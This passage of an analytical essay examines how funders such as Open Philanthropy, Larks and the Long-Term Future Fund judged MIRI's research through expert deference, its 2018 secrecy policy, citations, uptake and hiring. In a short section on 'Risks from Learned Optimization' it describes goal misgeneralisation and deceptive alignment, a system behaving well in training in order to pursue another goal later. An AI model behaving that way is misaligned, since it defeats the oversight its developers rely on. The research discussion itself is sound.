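An example that MIRI uses in its own defence shows the gap. *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) describes how Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in three lines of mathematics. Soares's point is that correct intuitions can exist long before anyone makes them precise, but in this case it took a different person to do so. Another of his examples is Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus well over a thousand years before it became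 easy to teach. A funder who backed Archimedes in the hope of a general theory would not have lived to see one.

It was also unclear in 2016 what MIRI had been right about, because no advanced AI system existed that could confirm or refute its warnings. In practice, being right meant that the funder had come to agree. Open Philanthropy reported that conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area. Even if MIRI persuaded the funder with good arguments, the funder's agreement was partly a result of MIRI's work and so could not be an independent check on it.

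Even MIRI's record of raising the alarm was mixed. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

### When past success brings in money by itself

Funders who reward a good record may also be rewarding luck. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested this with data from a Dutch programme that had awarded €2 billion in grants. Among researchers who had recently finished their doctorates, they compared those who scored just above the cut-off for an early grant with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups nearly the same, so any large difference between their later careers probably came from winning or losing the grant.

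Over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that what the winners achieved with the first grant helped them in later competitions, so winning itself seems to have been an advantage. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for further grants less often.

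For applicants so close to the cut-off, a past grant is almost no evidence of ability, and a funder who counts it as a sign of quality rewards the same luck twice. The study does not show that reputations are worthless in general, since applicants far above the cut-off may well have been better than those far below it. MIRI's position also differed from that of a young Dutch scientist because Open Philanthropy had examined its work in detail. But any other donors who treated Open Philanthropy's grants as part of MIRI's record needed to remember that the first of those grants came with an unfavourable review of the research.

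### What shared values can tell a funder

Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as well aligned with its values, particularly on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. This is useful to know before making a general support grant, because MIRI could spend the money on whatever it thought best and the funder could not specify in a contract which theorems to prove. A group that wanted the same outcome as the funder was more likely to drop work that no longer looked useful and to be frank about its failures.

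Shared values are much weaker evidence that the research is good. Suppose 80% of strong research groups in this small field share the funder's values, and so do 80% of weak ones. Then learning that a group shares them doesn't change the odds that it is strong, though it can still make the funder more confident that the group will spend the money on the intended problem.

"Thoughtful" is harder to interpret. A funder tends to find people thoughtful when they reason as it does, and such people are likely to share its blind spots. In 2019 Larks, a pseudonymous donor with a background in investment who compares AI safety organisations every year, similarly complained that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to look for someone very clever who "gets it", which could lead them to overfund good talkers and people they already knew. Larks preferred to rely more on past results. Karnofsky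 had earlier suspected the Singularity Institute of the same fault. He expected its confidence in its own rationality to make it too selective about whom it hired and whose criticism it took seriously.

Funders did not decide on resemblance alone, though. GiveWell saw the overlap in values in 2010 but still declined to recommend the Institute, and Open Philanthropy saw it in 2016 but rejected the larger grant.

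### Deferring to the people who know the subject best

The central point of Dewey's argument is sensible. When only a few people have studied a question for years, a newcomer who disagrees with them should allow for having missed something. How much the newcomer allows for this can matter more than their own analysis.

Suppose a funder's own reading suggests a 2% chance that a research agenda will greatly help, while the researchers put it at 80%. If the funder gives their view a weight of 1%, the combined estimate is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.8%. With a weight of 10% it is 9.8%. The estimate has more than tripled although nobody has produced a new theorem or argument. (Dewey, who reasoned in a different way, put the chance that the work would prove very helpful at around 10%.)

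The researchers' optimism is weak evidence for their agenda, because people who lose faith in an agenda tend to leave it. If 98% of the staff would be optimistic about a good agenda and 90% about a bad one, one person's optimism multiplies the odds that the agenda is good by only about 1.09. Dewey's case therefore depended on a stronger claim, that people with such good judgement would probably have noticed if the agenda was hopeless. He based his opinion of their judgement on five years of conversations and a large amount of their writing. Much of the record he cited was about recognising the risk from AI.

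One donor had a better test, which was whether ideas that the researchers at first couldn't explain later made sense. This donor gave MIRI money in 2016, after about three years of talking to its researchers, despite remaining unconvinced that its agenda was what AI safety needed. More than once, the researchers had failed to explain an idea and then succeeded over a year later. For example, the donor used to think that decision theory had almost nothing to do with AI safety, and later saw how it could matter. This was evidence that MIRI sometimes had sound intuitions before it could defend them. The donor also recognised that correct and natural ideas are usually easier to explain, so each failure should lower confidence somewhat. A fair measure would also have to count the intuitions that never became clear.

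Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to Christiano, the adviser who had studied the subject longest, and treated his relative optimism about MIRI as a reason to doubt its own unfavourable verdict. But deferring to him did not clearly favour MIRI, because he was developing a rival approach, in which an AI system would learn to reason from human examples and feedback. Dewey, relying heavily on Christiano's writing, thought this approach looked more promising than agent foundations and might leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

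Long experience is most valuable when people find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do thousands of times over a career. In 2016 nobody had seen a theory of alignment tested on a smarter-than-human machine. MIRI's researchers had found out whether their proofs worked and whether their definitions fitted together, so their experience deserved more weight on those questions than on whether the theory would make AI safer.

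### MIRI's decision to keep its results private

In November 2018 MIRI made its progress much harder for funders to judge by announcing that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI had started a new programme alongside agent foundations. It was building software to test its intuitions and looking for a new foundation for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Soares described some general themes and said that MIRI wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell, but he withheld the technical details.

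Soares's main worry was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated this with two mathematical tools. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the largest error that a computer's rounding could have caused. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory cannot classify photographs by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out.

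He also thought secrecy would speed up the work. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Secrecy would also save them the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas, which he expected to be of little use to outsiders.

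Soares said he expected the policy to make hiring harder for MIRI, reduce the scientific feedback it got, and make it harder to raise money, because donors would struggle to know "whether our work is worth supporting". These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was less short of money and could better withstand them.

The secrecy policy made a year without published results much less useful to donors for judging whether a group was productive. Suppose that, under ordinary rules, a productive group has a 90% chance of publishing a notable result in a given year and an unproductive group has a 50% chance. A donor who initially thinks the group is equally likely to be either should lower the chance that it is productive from 50% to about 17% after a year without results. If secrecy reduces those chances of publication to 20% and 10%, the donor should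 lower it only to about 47%. The policy protects a productive group from an unfair penalty, but it protects an unproductive one almost as well.

Donors could still extrapolate from older work. Soares told readers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new research probably wouldn't either, because it was trying to resolve the same sort of confusion in new ways. But the new research used different methods, and a group's success at proving theorems about ideal reasoners is only a rough guide to whether it can design an alternative to gradient descent.

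Some evidence suggested that MIRI's caution was sincere. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. MIRI had been careful with a result that later impressed an eminent outsider, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it used secrecy only to hide weak work. We cannot judge the quality of its research after 2018 from this episode.

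### How donors responded

Larks was unusually well placed to respond, having set out a method in the yearly comparisons before the policy existed. Larks judged each organisation mainly by the papers it had produced in the past year relative to its budget, much as an analyst would assess a company. New organisations would look worse on this method, but Larks thought people who knew them well should fund them, while less expert donors supported mature groups whose quality was easier to verify.

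Larks's *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017, describes MIRI's work as hard to judge independently and as requiring considerable belief in its long-term vision. MIRI had listed results on its research forum among its main achievements of the year. Larks considered most of these unfinished and would not credit them until MIRI wrote them up as papers. Larks also warned that MIRI might produce valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside".

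A year later, by Larks's count, MIRI had published almost nothing apart from a few pieces, such as a series of essays on agents that are part of their own environment. Larks thought that donors who refuse to fund secret research put pressure on researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but that donors who fund it on trust have no protection against people who have failed to produce anything, who enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or who are hiding misconduct. Larks had given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but stopped in 2018, and made the same decision in 2019, because of the lack of disclosure and also because of MIRI's large budget.

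Some readers thought this too strict. One replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public, since most academics ignored it and the few outsiders who engaged with it mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. But openness had allowed more checking than this reader acknowledged. Reviewers had found a gap in a proof in 2016, and logical induction could not have received its favourable review in 2017 if MIRI had never shown the result to anyone outside.

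A researcher whom MIRI funded made the stronger objection that donors can judge an organisation by its public output and treat the secret part as overhead. If the published work alone is worth the money, secrecy is no reason to refuse. This gives donors a safe minimum estimate of the organisation's value. The argument did not help MIRI much in 2018, when it was publishing very little and planned to spend about $4.8 million the following year.

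Larks and the readers also disagreed about how to treat MIRI's own reports. In 2019 MIRI admitted that its progress had been slower than it expected. Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that organisations differ more in how optimistically they describe themselves than in how well they are doing. A reader answered that an unflattering report is more believable than a flattering one, because a group trying to attract money would not choose to write it. This is a good reason to think MIRI was being honest, but an honest group can still misjudge its progress, and after 2018 few outsiders could correct MIRI if it did.

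Larks's opinion reached people who had not studied the subject. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, referred donors interested in AI safety to Larks's comparison and told those who only wanted to know which groups came out best to search for the conclusions. Larks had written the recommendations in a simple cipher so that readers would form their own view first.

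Many donors continued to trust MIRI. Its annual fundraiser opened a few days after the announcement, and MIRI (2018) reported that 345 donors gave $946,981, which was above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million. Nobody knows how much they would have given without the policy. Open Philanthropy made its third and fourth grants to MIRI after the policy was announced, and the fourth was its largest to MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund also funded MIRI during this period.

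Larks had suggested that a major donor could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Small donors would then have to trust that donor, as they had to trust the anonymous reviewer in 2017, but someone outside MIRI would have seen the work. Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction while it was still confidential, but Open Philanthropy cited no comparable review of the undisclosed research when it explained its grants in 2019 and 2020.

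## Looking at whether other researchers take up the work

MIRI kept most of its new research private after 2018, but its earlier results were public, so a funder could see whether other researchers used them. Extending a theorem takes an academic months of work, far more effort than calling it interesting. Dewey made the fullest use of this evidence in 2017, when he explained why he doubted that agent foundations would help.

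### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

Dewey expected good basic science of AI to win over a reasonable number of outside AI researchers, even if its style was unlike most work in the field. He also expected researchers to be more interested in a theory if it applied to the kind of systems they were building. Agent foundations had few strong advocates, even among researchers he considered thoughtful about AI risk, and the 2016 reviews had been mostly unenthusiastic. He concluded from this that the agenda was less likely to be good basic science and less likely to apply to systems like the ones being built then.

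Dewey partly accepted another possible explanation, that the way MIRI presented its work may have put outsiders off before they considered the research itself. MIRI was outside the university system, and its researchers explained their work and motives very differently from most academic papers.

He gave several reasons for thinking this could not explain the whole gap. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had admired the theorem-prover paper. If they had been reacting to MIRI's manner, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews. He had also talked at length with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and was fairly sure their doubts came from technical knowledge and research taste. He said their assessment was probably the biggest single piece of evidence.

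His other reason was that some of MIRI's ideas had spread. MIRI had also proposed research on value specification (giving a system the right goals) and corrigibility (building a system that lets people correct it). Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on both. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who led the centre, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. If computer scientists had been unwilling to take ideas from MIRI, they would have ignored these topics too.

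This is a good comparison because MIRI is the organisation in both cases, so dislike of MIRI is unlikely to explain the difference. But the topics also differed in how well they fitted existing research. Russell had worked for years on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, so value specification fitted a field that already had methods and researchers. Logical uncertainty lay between logic, philosophy and computer science, and no group of AI researchers was ready to take it up. A funder therefore can't tell from this comparison whether researchers passed over agent foundations because the work was poor or because it didn't belong to any existing field.

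Open Philanthropy had also helped fund the uptake it was observing at Russell's centre, having given the centre about $5.5 million in 2016. Russell was interested in the problem before the grant, but the number of students and papers depended partly on money. He had also taken up a problem that MIRI cared about rather than MIRI's results, so his work was evidence that he thought the problem mattered, but not that he thought well of MIRI's answers.

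A shortage of advocates is stronger evidence against a research agenda when more people have studied it. Suppose that an outsider who studies the agenda seriously has a 10% chance of becoming a strong advocate if it is good and a 2% chance if it is not. If 30 people have studied it and none has become an advocate, a funder who initially thought it had a 50% chance of being good should lower that to about 7%. If only five have studied it and none has become an advocate, the funder should lower it only to about 40%. Twelve people reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, and most of them read only a paper or two. Nobody knows how many others had read enough to form an opinion.

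Dewey said he did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested. He saw the neglect of the research as evidence against it, but neglect also meant that hardly anyone else would pay for it, so a grant would make more difference if the research turned out to be valuable. He wanted enough of the research to continue that other AI researchers could come across it and perhaps become advocates.

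### The exception Dewey raised himself

Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, but far fewer professional philosophers advocated for it than he would have expected for work that good. Decision theory was one of the four parts of agent foundations, so this exception came from within the agenda he doubted.

He resolved the conflict by attributing the philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He allowed that the same factors might explain AI researchers' lack of interest in the rest of the agenda. But he thought the cases differed, because he knew of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it, and he had no similar evidence for the other topics.

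It is sensible to trust a few careful readers over a count of advocates, but his evidence was thin. He relied mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers, and people who make time for an unfashionable theory are more likely than others to find it appealing. He also relied partly on the absence of good objections, but if few philosophers had read the work, that would explain the lack of objections as well as the lack of advocates.

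His main argument soon became weaker by his own rule. In October 2017, after he had published the argument, Open Philanthropy reported the favourable review of logical induction, which was the sort of evidence he had said was lacking. The review came from only one reader, but it made the gap between the two cases much smaller.

Others had already argued about the reception of MIRI's decision theory. Lewis complained in 2016 that MIRI had promoted it widely and that it had since remained obscure. Soares replied that it had drawn a lot of interest from decision theorists at a conference in Cambridge the year before. Some of the missing recognition came later. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of AI safety research that two researchers released in 2020, lists "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, as available since at least 2017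 but not published until 2020.

Much of the later interest came from outside philosophy. MIRI had asked how a program should play the prisoner's dilemma against a program that runs the same algorithm but is not an exact copy. Six researchers, including Fallenstein, Christiano and Yudkowsky, answered with FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. In *Math for AI safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, Levine (2026) explains why two FairBots do not wait for each other forever, although they seem bound to.

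Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, "if φ is provable, then φ". Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that whenever arithmetic proves a statement of this form, it also proves φ. So φ has a proof, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs.

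Levine describes a line of work that grew out of this. Andrew Critch, a co-author of logical induction, showed that the result still holds when the programs can search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. Critch, Dennis and Russell collected open problems about programs that can read each other's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied programs that simulate their opponents instead of proving things about them. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check the theory and built an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for particular pairs of programs.

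So Dewey was probably right that a lack of advocates among philosophers made this work look less valuable than it was. FairBot was already public when he wrote, and a funder who watched only philosophers would have missed the people most likely to use it. But the later research doesn't show that MIRI's general account of rational choice is correct, since a game theorist can study FairBot without accepting that account.

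### Publication in academic venues

Publication is the easiest kind of uptake to check. It adds little to what a funder learns from commissioning reviews, because acceptance means only that an editor and a few referees approved the paper.

When asked in 2016 whether the logical induction paper would appear in a journal or at a conference, MIRI said it was submitting the paper to journals. *Selected papers*, an undated list on Critch's website, describes it as under review. Garrabrant and colleagues posted a fifth version of the full paper in December 2020, and its public record still includes no journal reference. In 2017 they published a 15-page version, on logical non-omniscience (not knowing everything that follows from what one knows), in the *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*.

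The missing journal article is weak evidence about the theorem. Academics need publications to get jobs and promotions, but MIRI's staff did not. MIRI said that being outside academia let it do research that suited neither universities nor companies. A commenter who very roughly compared MIRI with Norwegian computer scientists also found that its peer-reviewed technical output seemed about the same as theirs, which was about half a paper to one paper per person each year.

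Logicians heard about logical induction early. *Logic and Computation Seminar* (Critch, 2016) announced a talk on it at the University of Pennsylvania, about two months after MIRI published the paper. The talk shows that academics were willing to listen and that the people best able to judge the result could learn about it, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the audience went on to use it.

After MIRI adopted its secrecy policy, funders could hardly use this measure to judge its work. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI entries for 2020 in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* were published versions of preprints from about 2017.

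### Who cites logical induction

The database's compilers wanted to help donors assess organisations and recorded a citation count for nearly every item that could have one. They warned that a count measures at best how much people discuss a paper, and compared relying on it to judging importance by what is most discussed on Twitter. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those about self-driving cars, can have a much wider audience and so dominate the rankings. A paper on logical uncertainty would seem minor in comparison even if everyone who needed it had read it.

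Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, argued in the comments that uptake should still count for more. He imagined a small group at MIRI working on verification (proving that a neural network obeys some rule) whose work few academics took up. He expected the group's papers to meet the database's criteria, yet the database had left out one of the two early academic papers on verification that gave many other researchers a promising approach to build on. He thought those two papers were strictly better than the imagined group's.

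One of the compilers replied that the imaginary papers might well get in, partly because MIRI would spell out their connection to advanced AI. The compiler agreed that they should not get in, but said a layman could not tell from the abstracts that the two academic papers were notable. Citation counts would not have solved this, because the compiler would have needed to know whether the citations came from research on the safety of advanced AI. Steinhardt's argument is strongest for a subject like verification, which already had many researchers who could try a new method. Even a very good paper cannot quickly attract many followers in a subject with only a handful of researchers.

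Who cites a paper is more informative. Five works from 2019 to 2026 that cite logical induction show some of the range, though they came from a search and are not a random sample.

MIRI's own researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019), which presents logical induction as an early attempt to extend Solomonoff's predictor to mathematical uncertainty. Critch wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger. Demski wrote another of the five with two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) comes from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Levine, a mathematician, is the most likely to be an outsider, though he was writing to recruit people to AI safety.

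At least four of the five therefore have an author who had worked at MIRI or written papers with its staff. Such people are likely to know the result and to want to mention it, so a funder should treat their citations as weaker evidence than the same number from strangers.

A paper can also cite a result without depending on it. *Heuristic Estimators* cites logical induction mainly to explain how its own approach differs. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well, whereas the Alignment Research Center wanted to estimate a quantity by reasoning from arguments about it. *ARCHES* praises the theory but points out that it sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Both papers count as citations, though neither uses the theorem to prove anything.

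There are signs of interest further away. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) lists logical induction among papers by philosophers and logicians on reasoners who are not logically omniscient, and thanks the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song for her support. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) cites logical induction along with several other papers from MIRI's programme. Ten years on, people were still working on this branch of theory, but they drew heavily on one small literature.

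### A paper that might have cited it

Missing citations can be informative too. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take up the philosopher Hilary Putnam's search for a system of probabilities for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses. The probabilities also had to be accessible, which they take to mean computable by a program. Logical induction was meant to answer a similar question.

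They prove that the two aims conflict if every theorem of arithmetic must have probability 1 and the probabilities always add up properly. If a program could compute such probabilities, it could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either the sentence or its negation, whichever kept the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a complete and consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can produce one.

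The best available alternative is a set of probabilities that a program approaches in the limit, with no way to tell how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues call this "wholly unsatisfying". They say they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest allowing sets of sentences that may be inconsistent.

Logical induction is an obvious candidate. A program can compute its prices on any day, those prices may be inconsistent, and they improve as proofs arrive. It might not have satisfied Mercier and colleagues, because its prices also come with no guaranteed rate of improvement. But researchers looking for this kind of function would normally discuss a well-known attempt and explain why it falls short, and Mercier and colleagues do not cite logical induction. The most natural explanation is that the result had not reached this part of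 philosophy, even though it had been public for almost ten years.

This is one paper, and its authors may have known of logical induction and left it out for some other reason. Still, it illustrates how uptake can be low even among people who have the problem a result addresses. Dewey's argument assumed that experts would recognize good work in an unfamiliar style, but here the experts seem not to have seen the work at all.

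### New results that build on it

The most demanding test of uptake is whether other people can use the idea to prove something new. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops an account of decision-making that resembles logical induction's account of belief. Most theories of rational choice assume that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. This assumption leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as in a game where the other players try to predict it.

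Their theory requires, roughly, that an agent test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward hold up. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 5 cents or accept a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts an average reward of 10 cents. An agent that always took the 5 cents would never find out whether the prediction was right. To meet the requirement, the agent has to keep trying the bet, and it will learn that the prediction is right even though it cannot compute the digits in time.

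Oesterheld and colleagues also describe which strategies several such agents can settle into when they play against one another. They call this a folk theorem, after a family of results in game theory that usually permit a wide range of outcomes. A designer can learn from such a result which outcomes are possible between rational agents, but often not which one will occur.

Two of the three authors were at Carnegie Mellon and one was at MIRI, so the work was only partly independent of MIRI. MIRI had hoped for academic collaborations like this when it released logical induction. This one took about seven years, longer than Open Philanthropy's whole series of grants to MIRI, so no funder could have waited for this evidence in 2017 or 2020.

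*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. An ordinary prediction market pays out once someone settles the question, so it can't price a claim that nobody will ever prove or refute. A market in mathematical sentences that paid out only on proofs would price how likely a sentence is to be provable rather than true. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world, so even an unprovable sentence can have a probability above zero. The 2024 paper adapts this approach to claims outside mathematics that nobody can check.

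Levine connects logical induction to FairBot. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or it doesn't, so it cannot act on strong evidence that falls short of proof. A program that used logical induction could estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent was to cooperate and revise that estimate as it found proofs. This is a suggestion for further research, but it joins two separate MIRI topics, and an outside mathematician thought the connection worth teaching.

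By 2026, AI systems had weakened this sign too, by making follow-up results easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues' system writes its proofs automatically, and Levine says he wrote his survey with AI collaborators. A funder now learns more from commitments that still take a lot of work, such as a professor building a doctoral student's project around the idea.

### Why "Risks from Learned Optimization" spread further

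In 2019 five researchers, including Garrabrant, published "Risks from Learned Optimization". They argued that training a neural network could produce a system that searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might not be the one it was trained for. People often compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. In early 2021 MIRI's home page listed the paper next to "Logical Induction" under recent papers, but its ideas spread much more widely through AI safety research than those in "Logical Induction".

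The two papers share an author and an organisation, so MIRI's reputation cannot explain much of the difference in uptake. Greater certainty does not explain it either, because "Logical Induction" proves a theorem, while the paper that spread further, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), argues that something might happen. The 2019 paper may have been more relevant, since it was about how developers actually build AI systems, but researchers took it up long before anyone could say how often the danger it describes would occur.

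Part of the paper was certainly easier to test. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues on what researchers now call goal misgeneralisation. In one, they trained an agent on a video game with a coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to pursue the wrong thing. An ordinary machine learning group could run and publish an experiment like this. The experiment does not show that the agent was searching internally for ways to reach a goal, so the paper's central claim was harder to test than its best-known consequence.

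The paper was also easier to explain, because following it didn't require mathematical logic. It gave people names for things they wanted to discuss, such as "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system's own goal to match the one used in training. It also warned about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only to pursue another goal later. People discussed this risk widely for years before experimenters had much evidence of anything like it. This suggests that a clear explanation was enough to spread an idea within AI safety, while experiments helped it reach other machine learning researchers.

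One comparison cannot separate these causes, because the 2019 paper was both easier to test and easier to explain. Neither advantage depends on an idea's long-term value. Researchers prefer questions they can make progress on with existing systems, so theoretical work about future systems will usually spread slowly whether it is good or bad. Slow uptake is therefore weak evidence about the work's eventual value. It is better evidence for Dewey's narrower conclusion that agent foundations did not apply to the AI systems of the time. If it had applied, researchers would have had an immediate reason to use it.

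### Telling neglect from popularity in a small circle

A funder that judges work by its uptake can dismiss good work because it belongs to no established field and few people have read it. The funder can also overrate work that is popular in a small community whose members read the same forums, attend the same workshops and depend on the same funders. Twenty citations from such a community may reflect a few people's enthusiasm, repeated by their friends. The funder may even have caused some of the popularity, because researchers notice which topics get grants.

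A funder cannot detect either mistake from the total number of users. Suppose two theories each have 22 users. For each theory, 40 people inside the community have studied it and 20 of them use it. Five outsiders have studied theory A and 2 of them use it, while 100 outsiders have studied theory B and only 2 use it. So 40% of the outsiders who studied A use it, compared with 2% for B. A looks neglected and B looks popular mainly inside the community, although A's figure could easily be luck because only five outsiders have studied it.

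Logical induction looks more like A on the evidence here. A few people from outside MIRI built on it or taught it, and philosophers with a closely related problem overlooked it. But nobody has counted the outsiders who studied it and gave up, and those who leave no trace are the most likely to have been unimpressed. The outsiders who used it were also mostly people already interested in AI safety.

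A funder could get a better figure by choosing researchers with no ties to the group, paying them to study the work, and checking two or three years later whether any of them had used it. This would fix the number of readers in advance and prevent enthusiasts from selecting themselves. Open Philanthropy took the first step in 2016 when it chose its external reviewers. It would also have had to ask them to study logical induction, and then ask around the time of the 2019 grant whether they had used it.

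## Treating good hires as evidence of good research

Taking a job with a research group usually means giving up other work, while citing a theorem the group proved takes little effort. A capable person with good alternatives therefore has reason to study the group's research programme closely before joining. A funder who cannot judge the programme may take each such recruit as a sign that someone capable has examined it and thought it worthwhile.

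A hire is stronger evidence of good research when the quality of the research has more effect on the candidate's decision. Suppose an engineer with an offer from MIRI has a 30% chance of accepting if the research is promising and a 10% chance if it is not. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the research is promising by 3. If the engineer cares so much about preventing a catastrophe that the chances are 60% and 50%, MIRI will find it easier to hire, but an acceptance will multiply the odds by only 1.2.

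### How funders used MIRI's staff

In 2016 Open Philanthropy used research to judge hires. It asked for papers by newer staff, because the latest recruits were a reasonable guide to what future recruits would do.

Open Philanthropy expected that MIRI's growth would mostly not draw researchers away from places where they might do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. This made a grant look less likely to harm the field, but it also made the recruits weaker evidence of good research, because someone who turns down a leading laboratory to join MIRI shows more confidence in it than someone who never wanted to work at one.

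Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund cited MIRI's hires as evidence in the organisation's favour. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019), which explains that round's grants, he called MIRI's staff exceptionally competent. He pointed out that its programmers included very early employees of the start-ups Triplebyte, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Quixey, as well as Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. Habryka judged research progress separately, so he was not claiming that MIRI's theory must be sound because good engineers had joined. A donor who drew that conclusion from the hires would have to assume that competent people would not work on a hopeless agenda.

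Habryka also used staffing as evidence against a grantee. He worried that the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops with MIRI, had lost all its founding staff and seemed to be struggling to attract top talent. He did not discuss departures in his case for MIRI, although three of the four researchers it had hired in 2015 had left by then. MIRI was better off in one respect, since Yudkowsky and Soares were still there.

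### Whom MIRI hired between 2015 and 2020

MIRI began 2015 with three researchers. That summer it held six workshops and sponsored a three-week programme for summer fellows, and it offered jobs to two people who attended these events. One was Scott Garrabrant, later the lead author of "Logical Induction". The other was Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer and the lead author of the paper that introduced FairBot. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) counted four new full-time researchers that year, which left a team of six after Soares moved into management. Bárász, who postponed his start until 2016, was not among the four, and he does not appear in MIRI's July 2017 list of new researchers.

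The table shows the researchers whom MIRI named as joining, and the ties to MIRI that its own posts mention.

| Joined | Researchers | Known earlier ties to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant | Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time; Critch had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality; Garrabrant had been a summer fellow |
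| 2017 | Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Jesse Liptrap, Nick Tarleton | Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski had contributed to its research; Tarleton had attended the first summer fellows programme |
| 2018 | Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun, Edward Kmett, James Payor | Weinstein-Raun had attended a workshop for engineers |
| 2019 to early 2020 | Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter, Rafe Kennedy, Seraphina Nix | Hubinger had written "Risks from Learned Optimization" with Garrabrant and others |

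Liptrap and Tarleton were the first engineers hired in a larger expansion. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) aimed to add about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. Two years later, MIRI (2019) had added eight and expected a ninth in February, for a total of 20, including one person on trial. These figures imply a team of about 11 when the expansion began.

Most of the new recruits came through free four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. Shlegeris admitted people he thought would probably meet MIRI's technical standard for hiring. MIRI (2018) reported that its summer fellows programme, which suited mathematicians better, received more than 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 applications for 20 places in 2017. The acceptance rate therefore fell from 40% to less than 18%, but this could be because more weak candidates applied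 as interest in AI safety grew generally.

MIRI published much less about who left than about who joined. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions the departures of LaVictoire and Taylor in the same sentence as four arrivals. Critch had also left by April 2019, so Garrabrant was the only one of the four 2015 recruits still at MIRI. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) acknowledges that some staff were leaving as the organisation changed direction, but gives no names or numbers. Outsiders could therefore count arrivals fairly well but could not calculate how many of the later recruits had stayed.

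### Garrabrant and the engineers

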